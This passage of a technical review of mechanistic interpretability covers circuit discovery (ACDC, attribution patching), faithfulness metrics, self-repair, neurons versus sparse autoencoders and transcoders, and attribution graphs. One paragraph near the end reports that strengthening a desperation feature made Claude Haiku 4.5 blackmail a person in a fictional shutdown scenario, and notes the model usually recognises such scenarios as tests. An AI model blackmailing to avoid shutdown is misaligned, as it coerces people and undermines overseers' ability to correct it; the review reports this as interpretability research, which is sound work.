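Repeating the patching for each new behaviour takes a lot of work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated it with an algorithm called ACDC, which treats heads and MLPs as nodes and the connections between them as edges. Working from the output back to the input, ACDC replaces the signal on one edge at a time with its value from a corrupted prompt. If the replacement increases the KL divergence from the full model's output by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently.

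ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand. Every head in the IOI circuit that Conmy and colleagues present was among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. But the results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts and on the metric. ACDC recovered the IOI circuit less well when it used the logit difference instead of KL divergence, and on one task the order in which it tested the edges affected the outcome. Order can matter because when two edges carry the same information, the algorithm can drop whichever it tests first.

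Testing thousands of edges one by one is also slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together, using the gradient, which is the rate at which the output measure changes when an activation changes slightly. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the formula as

ΔM = ∂M/∂f(x) · (f(x̃) − f(x)).

M is the measure, such as the logit difference, and f(x) and f(x̃) are a component's activations on the two prompts. The method needs only two forward runs and one backward run to get the gradients, regardless of the number of components. Edge attribution patching applies the same idea to the connections between components.

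The estimate assumes that the measure changes at a constant rate from one activation to the other. This fails at any unit that switches on or off in between. In the original film-review network, the sum entering B is −1 for "long" and 1 for "not good". Copying the sum from "not good" into the run on "long" activates B and lowers the score by 4. But attribution patching estimates no effect, because B is off at "long" and a slight change does not turn it on, so the gradient is zero. When the sum from "long" is copied into the run on "not good", the gradient is −4 and the sum falls by 2, so the estimate is +8, twice the true change. A similar problem occurs with attention. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, small changes to its query have almost no effect, even if a large change would redirect it.

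A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradients at several points between the two inputs. In this example, the gradient is 0 over half the distance and −4 over the other half. Multiplying the average, −2, by the change of 2 gives the correct effect, −4. EAP-IG needs more runs, but far fewer than testing every edge. Other methods train a mask that selects which edges to keep.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

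Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. They write F(M) for the full model's average logit difference. F(C) is the same average for the circuit alone, which they isolate by replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with its average output over prompts that contain three different names.

**Faithfulness** requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's, so it recovered 87% of it. This result covers only the attention heads, because the team left all the MLPs in place. Removing every MLP after the first reduced the full model's logit difference to −1.1, so the MLPs do something essential that the circuit doesn't explain.

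**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same parts. Suppose a model contains two separate mechanisms and either can produce the answer. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful, but removing that mechanism disables the circuit and not the model. For every set K of parts in the circuit, the difference

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should therefore be small. There are too many sets to test them all. The difference was small for random sets and for whole types of head, but a search for the worst cases found sets with differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed several types of head, and the team could not say what was missing.

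**Minimality** requires every part to matter. For each head v, there should be some set K such that removing v makes a clear difference once K is gone:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|.

A redundant head can count as necessary once its substitutes have been removed. With the other three S-inhibition heads removed, removing head 8.10 (head 10 in layer 8) lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. For one backup head, the drop was only from 0.45 to 0.41, about 1% of the full model's logit difference. All 26 heads met the 1% standard, but that standard is lenient.

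If the team had tested only faithfulness, they would have preferred a worse explanation. They also tried a circuit of 13 heads with no negative or backup name movers. It came within 0.1 of the full model, but matched it badly once they removed whole types of head.

The team also used the circuit to predict an error. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause mistakes. When the team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, the model gave the wrong name the higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated John's name instead, the error rate fell to 0.4%, so an extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The team admits that someone could have thought of such prompts without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary"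 on these prompts, a behaviour the original analysis doesn't cover.

### Causal scrubbing

These tests check which heads belong to the circuit, but not whether each head works as described. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests the description. The researcher first states which property of the input each part represents. If this is right, replacing a part's activation with its value from any other input that shares the property should not affect the behaviour. The researcher makes all these replacements together, along every path, and gives the parts that supposedly don't matter activations from random inputs, then measures how much of the behaviour remains.

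If unit B in the film-review network detected negation, its values on "not good" and "not long" would be interchangeable, because both phrases contain a negation. But B is 1 on "not good" and 0 on "not long", and copying the 0 into the run on "not good" changes the score from −2 to 2. The claim that B detects negated praise passes this test, because B is 0 on all three other phrases.

The experiment on the S-inhibition heads applies the same logic on a smaller scale, and it showed that the account of these heads was incomplete. If they passed on only the position of the first "John", swapping their outputs between prompts with different names in the same positions would have no effect. The swap lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45, so they must pass on more than position. The same kind of swap in the duplicate token and induction heads had less than 8% of the effect of patching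 the S-inhibition heads. Those earlier heads therefore supply mainly position, and the S-inhibition heads must get the name some other way, perhaps directly from the second "John".

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that full causal scrubbing is often impractical, because it requires separating every path through the network and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. A very weak explanation can also pass the test. For example, if the explanation is that every detail of the input matters to every part of the network, no two inputs are interchangeable, so the test changes nothing.

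### Why the score depends on the edit

The 87% figure for the IOI circuit depends on how the team removed the other heads. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. When they varied the procedure for the IOI circuit, replacing activations with values from individual prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, although the difference was statistically clear only when they ablated whole heads. Ablating the heads at every token position, instead of leaving the positions named in the circuit intact, also lowered the score.

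Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at the specified positions, which best matches the original claim, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Testing whole components instead of specific connections can mislead badly in other circuits too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that, on a copying task, keeping all the outgoing connections of the selected components, instead of only the selected ones, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

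The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after the percentage is taken. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives a score of 100%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they took the percentages first. The scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit that matches the model on average may not match it on a given prompt. Some of this variation may be systematic. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work from 2026 in which Franco and colleagues traced a separate IOI circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fell into families.

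The choice of ablation also affects how much of the behaviour a circuit has to account for. Replacing an activation with its average over similar prompts keeps the information those prompts share, such as the fact that a name comes next, while setting it to zero removes that information too. A circuit tested with averages therefore needs only the parts that select between two names, but one tested with zeros also needs the parts that make the model output a name at all.

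Miller and colleagues show that the choice of intervention can change which connections count as part of a circuit. Their example is a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, which calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Swapping in the connection's value from another input therefore changes nothing, so that test leaves it out of the circuit. Setting the value to zero destroys the information about position, so the connection then counts as part of the circuit. Conmy and colleagues had swapped in values from other inputs when running their search algorithms, but scored the results against the circuit defined by setting values to zero. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit defined by swapping, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

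### When later parts compensate

Wang and colleagues ran into a further problem when they removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they named backup name movers, copied the name instead. The negative name movers reduced the logit difference less, and one began to increase it. The team suggested that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network, had made the model robust to losing heads.

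In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for this effect, which they call self-repair, in ordinary text. They measure it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the removed head's direct contribution. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit directly, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Removing heads in the later layers of several models led to self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes removing a head even raised the logit.

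Rushing and Nanda identified two causes. The first is LayerNorm, the rescaling step before the logits, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. A head that supports the prediction usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. This amplification made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat that figure as only a rough indication. The effect was more consistent when the head's output was replaced with zeros than when it was replaced with values from other text.

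The second cause is that later neurons stop counteracting the removed head. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. On many tokens, a few such neurons accounted for much of the self-repair in the last MLP, but the neurons differed from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

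Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one, and that it is this standing opposition. Instead of removing a part, they change it by degrees between its values on two matched prompts with opposite answers. They call the amount the dose, λ, where +1 is the original value, −1 is the value from the other prompt and 0 is the midpoint. Setting the activation to v gives a dose of

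λ = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where m is the midpoint and Δ is the other prompt's value minus the original. If a head's activation is 6 on the original prompt and 4 on the other, then m is 5 and Δ is −2. Replacing the activation with 5 gives a dose of 0, but setting it to zero gives a dose of −5. Zero ablation therefore pushes the head far beyond the opposite answer instead of making it neutral.

If backup heads switched on only when the name movers failed, their contribution should stay flat at first and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues predicted a straight line instead,

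contribution = own + γλ,

with a negative γ for parts that oppose the name movers. They varied two of the name movers in GPT-2 small and measured the ten circuit heads that lie in later layers. Seven followed the line, and all seven had a negative γ. One of the negative name movers gave a curve, apparently because it responded mainly through the other. When the team controlled that head along with the name movers, the curve straightened.

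This supports the idea that much of the apparent repair in the IOI circuit is a response that was already present. The test covers only ten heads, and the extra doses used to check the line lay between those used to fit it, so other smooth curves might also fit. The results also show that average ablation works unevenly across heads. The average fell outside the range between the two natural values on 40% of prompt pairs for head 9.6, compared with 8% for head 9.9.

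Ablation is still useful for finding circuits despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if ablation understates their effect. But a researcher may wrongly include or leave out parts whose effects are near the cut-off.

### The same task in other models

Two studies from 2026 suggest that other models solve this task with a different arrangement of parts. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer at the last token. They replaced these heads' outputs with those from a prompt with the opposite answer, and counted the set as sufficient if the model switched to that answer on more than 90% of prompts. GPT-2 small needed three heads. Five models with the same architecture, differing from one another only in their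 random starting point, needed two each, although all six models were about 99% accurate. These sets are much smaller than the 26-head circuit because they leave out the earlier steps that work out the answer.

In ten training runs of another model, Pythia-160m, the number of heads ranged from one to five. It also changed during training. In one run, the share of prompts on which the best single head could carry the answer fell from 93% to 29%, while the model's accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%.

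He and colleagues also measured how often small samples lead to false claims about circuits. They set the threshold half a percentage point above what the best set of heads could achieve, yet some set still passed 38% of the time when scores were estimated from 100 prompts, and 16% of the time with 2,000. This happens partly because a search compares many sets, and the best score is often high by chance. One good example is enough to show that a small set is sufficient, but showing that no smaller set would do requires ruling out every alternative. In models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, testing all the single heads took about 1,000 interventions, and testing all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000.

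*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compares six models on the same task, including GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2. It removes a small set of directions from the residual stream at the repeated name, at the end of the prompt, or at both. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, five of the models scored at least 0.72 with the directions removed at one position, and at most 0.55 with them removed at both. In the sixth, GPT-2 small, removing them at the repeated name alone lowered the score to 0.52. Removing more directions at a single position also brought the score close to chance in some of the other models, but not in GPT-2 large or Llama-3.1. In those two models, an experiment that disturbs one position at a time would miss much of what the other position contributes.

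## Should explanations be built from neurons or from learned features?

The IOI circuit leaves out the MLPs of GPT-2 small, although the model cannot do the task without them. Each MLP has 3,072 neurons, so explaining what it does requires units smaller than the whole layer. Researchers can use the neurons themselves or train a second network to describe the layer's activity in new units.

For several years most of the field preferred learned features to neurons, because so many neurons seemed polysemantic. Cammarata recalls two results from 2023 in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Researchers at Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

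Superposition would explain these results. It would also mean that the features still exist as directions, so a suitable method could recover them.

### Training a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder first computes a list of feature activations, f. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give a formula equivalent to

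f = g(W(x − b) + c).

Each row of the matrix W is a pattern to look for, b and c are learned offsets, and g is traditionally ReLU. The decoder multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's dictionary vector and adds up the results:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training then reduces the average, over many activation vectors, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the SAE's reconstruction of it. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature, and λ sets its weight. The dictionary vectors have a fixed length, since otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors to compensate. Some variants drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

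Suppose two neurons have activations 3 and 4, so x = (3, 4), and the dictionary contains d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can reconstruct x exactly as 3d₁ + 4d₂ or as 5d₃. With λ = 0.1, the sparsity penalty is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so training pushes the SAE towards using d₃, a single feature that combines both neurons. If the neurons take these values whenever the text is about boats, a researcher can label d₃ "boats".

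A transcoder has the same design but a different target. As nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, explains, it usually receives the vector that enters an MLP and learns to reproduce the vector that comes out. If y is the MLP's true output and ŷ the transcoder's, the objective is

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

A transcoder feature therefore detects a pattern and adds a vector, much as a neuron does, and represents a step in a computation. Only a few features should be active at once. In transcoders that nuppal trained on the queries and keys of GPT-2's attention heads, about 10 to 20 features were active per token.

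Neither objective contains a term for how the network computes its output, which can matter even in the film-review network. Its units A (praise) and B (negated praise) contribute 2A − 4B to the score. A transcoder could get the same scores from two other features: praise without negation, which adds 2, and negated praise, which subtracts 2. On "not good", the network's own units contribute 2 and −4. If every output vector has length 1, that is a total activity of 6, whereas the transcoder needs only one feature with an activity of 2. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower for the transcoder's version, which also reconstructs the output perfectly. But in that version, removing the feature for negated praise on "not good" would give a score of 0, while removing B from the network gives 2.

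Arora and colleagues list further drawbacks of learned dictionaries. The dictionaries leave an error that nobody can interpret, and refitting them to follow a model through training takes extra computation. Their features also show splitting, where several narrow features divide up one concept, and absorption, where a general feature does not fire on cases that a more specific one covers. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might not fire on "snake" because a snake feature already covers it.

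### A circuit of a few hundred neurons

If each neuron mixed many unrelated concepts, a circuit built from neurons should need very many of them. Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with subject-verb agreement. The model should prefer "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like", and "do" to "does" after "The athletes that the managers like". The team used 300 such pairs for each of four sentence types to choose the neurons, and 40 other pairs to test the circuit. They set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation and measured the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. They scaled this difference so that 0 is the result with every neuron ablated and 1 is the result of the full model.

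About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to a perfect score, and ablating them did nearly as much damage as ablating every neuron. Circuits built from SAE features were not clearly smaller.

Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they measured the MLP's output vector, which mixes the contributions of all the neurons. Measuring the neurons' activations before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that individual neurons are natural units because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. The rest of the improvement came from RelP, a different way of estimating each neuron's effect. For each prompt, RelP fixes the attention weights, the rescaling factors and part of each neuron's nonlinear function at the values they take on that prompt. The network then behaves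 almost linearly, so one backward run is enough to estimate the effects.

These circuits contain only MLP neurons, so they do not explain how attention heads carry the grammatical number of "athlete" to the end of the phrase. A small circuit could also consist of neurons whose roles nobody can describe. But the team found groups of neurons with recognisable roles in a second task, in which the model must go from a city to its state and then to the state capital. Steering the group that represented the state changed the answer.

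Neurons in Llama and most other recent models have a more complicated structure than ReLU neurons. Each one computes two signals from the residual stream, a gate g and a second signal u, and its activation is

a = SiLU(g) × u.

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and close to 0 when g is very negative. If g is 3, SiLU(g) is 2.86, and the activation is 11.4 when u is 4 and −11.4 when u is −4. If g is −3, SiLU(g) is −0.14, and the same values of u give activations of only −0.6 and 0.6. Large positive and large negative activations therefore occur on different inputs, and they push the residual stream in opposite directions. Researchers often describe the two signs separately, as the two poles of the neuron.

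### Did researchers misread the evidence for superposition?

Cammarata, who worked on the early InceptionV1 research, now argues that the field drew the wrong conclusion from it. The best-known example in *Zoom In* was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. The team thought the network was storing the car signal there for later neurons to recover. Re-examination showed that no later neuron uses that combination, and Cammarata knows of no other published circuit like it.

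Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the model with newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which larger networks divided among several neurons. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, the smaller networks should instead have combined unrelated things in single neurons.

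Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what the essay calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that detects one thing starts to detect something close to it as well. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron would not understand why it responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself".

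A neuron that fires on seemingly unrelated inputs sometimes has the same effect on the output in each case. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, since the tool is John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

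People may also lack the concept that unites a neuron's responses. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of entropy, which rises when two gases mix and in many other situations. Someone who had never heard of entropy would think a neuron that tracked it was responding to unrelated things.

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one accepts as a single job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Because a resourceful interpreter can find something in common between almost any two texts, the estimate needs support from tests that use the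 descriptions to make predictions.

The essay attracted a lot of attention and some sharp criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news item summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports three objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton, whose colleagues at ARC could not fully explain a network with 432 weights, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. According to the same news item, the author replied that some readers had taken the claims too far, that how much combinations of neurons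 matter is still an open question, and that technical results would follow.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. When they ablated the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations on each forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones it affects. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

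inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that the sparsity figures come from a single model. The critique applied the same limit, a 2.9% rise in loss, to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the number of neurons per token still went up:

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
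| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The critique also points out that Tigges and colleagues did not alter the expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how each model sorts tokens among its experts.

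These counts show that a large model would not be easy to explain even if its individual neurons were readable, since someone would still have to work out how hundreds of thousands of them interact on each token. None of this means that individual neurons are hard to read. The counts also cover everything a model needs to predict ordinary text about as well as before, and a circuit for one narrow behaviour can be far smaller, such as the 200 neurons for verb agreement.

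The argument against superposition may also apply only to neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need to compress is much greater. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 numbers per token to carry information to and from 36,864 neurons. Linsefors thinks that superposition in the neurons as well would cause too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worth it. If this is right, researchers could interpret the MLPs neuron by neuron but would still need learned directions to describe the information passed between them.

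### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Learned features and neurons often overlap. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many of the features in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models are nearly copies of single neurons.

To compare the two, they needed an input pattern for each pole of a gated neuron. When the gate is large, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the activation is approximately

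g × u = ((g + u)² − (g − u)²)/4.

The neuron's activation is strongly positive when g + u is large and strongly negative when g − u is large, so the sum and difference of its two input patterns describe what drives it in each direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if it closely matches one neuron in both its input pattern and the vector it adds. They measure each match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, and usually require at least 0.6 or 0.7 for both.

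Neuron features were rare in early layers but common from about the middle of the models onwards. In the late layers of the Gemma models, their share of the dictionary rose from 5.9% in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest. They fire much more often than other features, so they made up a larger share of all feature activations, between 57.9% and 82.8%. A researcher could therefore have got most of a transcoder's information about a late layer directly from the neurons, although a neuron feature typically fires only about a third as often as its neuron.

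If a dictionary recovers features that exist in the network, training it again from a different random start should recover them again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders of several sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features with a close match in the other run:

| Features in dictionary | Found in both runs | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
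| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 (74%) |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 (67%) |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

A dictionary about 30 times larger contained only 2.2 times as many stable features, meaning features with a counterpart in the second run. The largest dictionary had 22,000 of them, which was 2% of its features and close to the layer's 20,480 neuron poles. But about half of these stable features were not neuron features, so the neurons don't account for everything that transcoders find reliably.

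Chance seems to determine the direction of many of the unstable features. In one type of transcoder, features that matched no neuron often stayed close to their random starting values. When the team set the initial input patterns to those of neurons, 92% of the features still resembled a neuron after training, compared with 11% after a random start. The transcoder that started from neurons reached the same loss faster. The training objective evidently does little to favour either of these two very different dictionaries.

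Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone did equally well, while its other features together scored about 0.05. The film-review transcoder fails similarly, since it matches the network's outputs without responding to input changes as the network does.

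### Reconstruction against prediction

A dictionary may also reproduce details of an MLP's output that have little effect on the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced the MLP with only its most active neurons on each token, which gave a high KL divergence from the original model's predictions. They then trained one linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons. This reduced the KL divergence below that of the transcoders, although the reconstruction error stayed much higher. Adding further terms to the correction reduced the reconstruction error without improving the predictions.

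The comparison is not quite even, because the team trained the linear map partly to reduce the KL divergence, and the standard transcoder objective has no such term. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the training rather than the neurons. The experiment still shows that a lower reconstruction error need not mean a better replacement for the MLP.

Transcoders did much better than neurons at very specific concepts. The team took 1,500 two-word phrases from web text and looked for the neuron and the transcoder feature that best signalled each one. The neurons' average score as classifiers was 0.988, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when the team looked up the text that activated each chosen unit most strongly, the transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neuron in almost none. A neuron can help to distinguish texts with a phrase from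 texts without it even if it mainly responds to something else.

In a similar case, Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red". The model activated three polysemantic neurons in one layer, none of them specific to red. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons did isolate the colour. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that some neurons really are polysemantic and that a dictionary can separate their meanings.

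However, they are unsure whether the original model uses such fine-grained features, because the training objective rewards a large dictionary for devoting a unit to any common pattern in the text. Their evidence is stronger for neuron features. In transcoders for Llama-3.1-8B, only the features that corresponded to the neurons used for addition had a strong effect on it, and ablating their contributions lowered the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Neurons are therefore the better starting point for late MLP layers, and a dictionary feature that matches no neuron needs separate evidence that the model relies on it.

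### Testing a description

Researchers usually label a unit by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, and language models now do most of this reading. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each one, then tested the descriptions in several ways.

Detection tests whether someone who has only a neuron's description can tell which passages activate the neuron. A judge model did this with 95% accuracy when the alternatives were random passages. This shows that the descriptions are informative, but random passages are easy to reject. If a neuron responds to the Titanic, the description "ships" would score almost as well as "the Titanic", because few random passages mention ships. Passages about other ships would be a harder test.

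**Simulation** requires the judge to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token. Tigges and colleagues replaced the real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much of the damage from ablating the neuron this repaired, as a share of the most that could be repaired. The score was 73%. For example, if ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.10 and the best possible substitute would remove 0.08 of that increase, a score of 73% means that the simulated activations removed about 0.058. The score is not the percentage of activations the judge predicted correctly, and it applies only where the neuron fires strongly.

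**Writing inputs** reverses the process. The team's method could use a description to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. When this works, the description has identified something that activates the neuron, though the neuron may also respond to other things.

All three tests work best at the extremes, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's activations, where neurons also have most of their effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski similarly found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but clearly harder when the test included weaker activations. The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one purpose of the field was to anticipate problematic behaviour in unexpected situations. A description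 that works on ordinary text may be wrong in those situations.

A unit can also pass tests of this kind without the network having learned anything. Researchers have trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and automated scoring rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so an SAE can learn a unit that fires on "green", and a judge can describe that unit and predict when it will fire. Because this regularity comes from the text, high scores do not show that a feature is part of a learned computation. Comparing results with those from a random network would be a useful control for any new method of finding or describing features.

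The remaining test is whether a description predicts what a feature does to the output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a set of preliminary notes, describes two features that both fire on the word "green" and promote green-related tokens. The model answers "Green" when asked for the colour of grass. Inhibiting one of the features changes the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other does not change it.

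The researchers found the difference by looking at the later features that each one feeds. The first feeds features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The second feeds features for writing colours as the hexadecimal codes used in programming. This suggested that the second feature should matter when the model is asked for a hex code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and inhibited that feature, the answer changed from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue.

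They then collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike by the usual descriptions, with only one in each group that changed the answer to a given prompt. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, had to rank the candidates. The score for each group was

(rank of the right feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1),

so 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
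|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating texts, plus the later features it feeds | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Predictions from the activating texts alone were barely better than guessing, partly because the researchers chose groups in which these texts looked similar. Adding the feature's connections helped, but the predictions remained poor. Ten groups is a small sample. Even so, a label can accurately describe what activates a feature and still give little information about its effects.

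Anthropic applied the same idea to several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. It tested them in a fictional scenario where an AI assistant learns that it faces shutdown and could blackmail the person responsible. The model normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. One feature was connected to later features about acting on desperation, and the others mostly to features about discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model resort to blackmail, while strengthening any of the others had no effect.

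## How are features traced to a language model's answer?

The experiments on "green" and on desperation both depended on knowing which later features each feature influences. Researchers usually trace these connections with an attribution graph, a diagram for one prompt that shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024.

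### Building a graph for one prompt

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP, so a concept that the model keeps strengthening from layer to layer shows up as a separate feature in each. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. The estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all the layers so far:

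ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ).

Here a(1) is the list of feature activations at layer 1, and the columns of the matrix D(1→ℓ) are the vectors that those features add at layer ℓ. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active on each token. The one for Haiku had 30 million, with about 235 active.

Sharing features across layers shortens the chains of features a person has to follow. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer transcoder needed only features from the first layer. But the ordinary transcoders also showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another, which the cross-layer graph leaves out. If the original model also works that way, the simpler graph describes it inaccurately.

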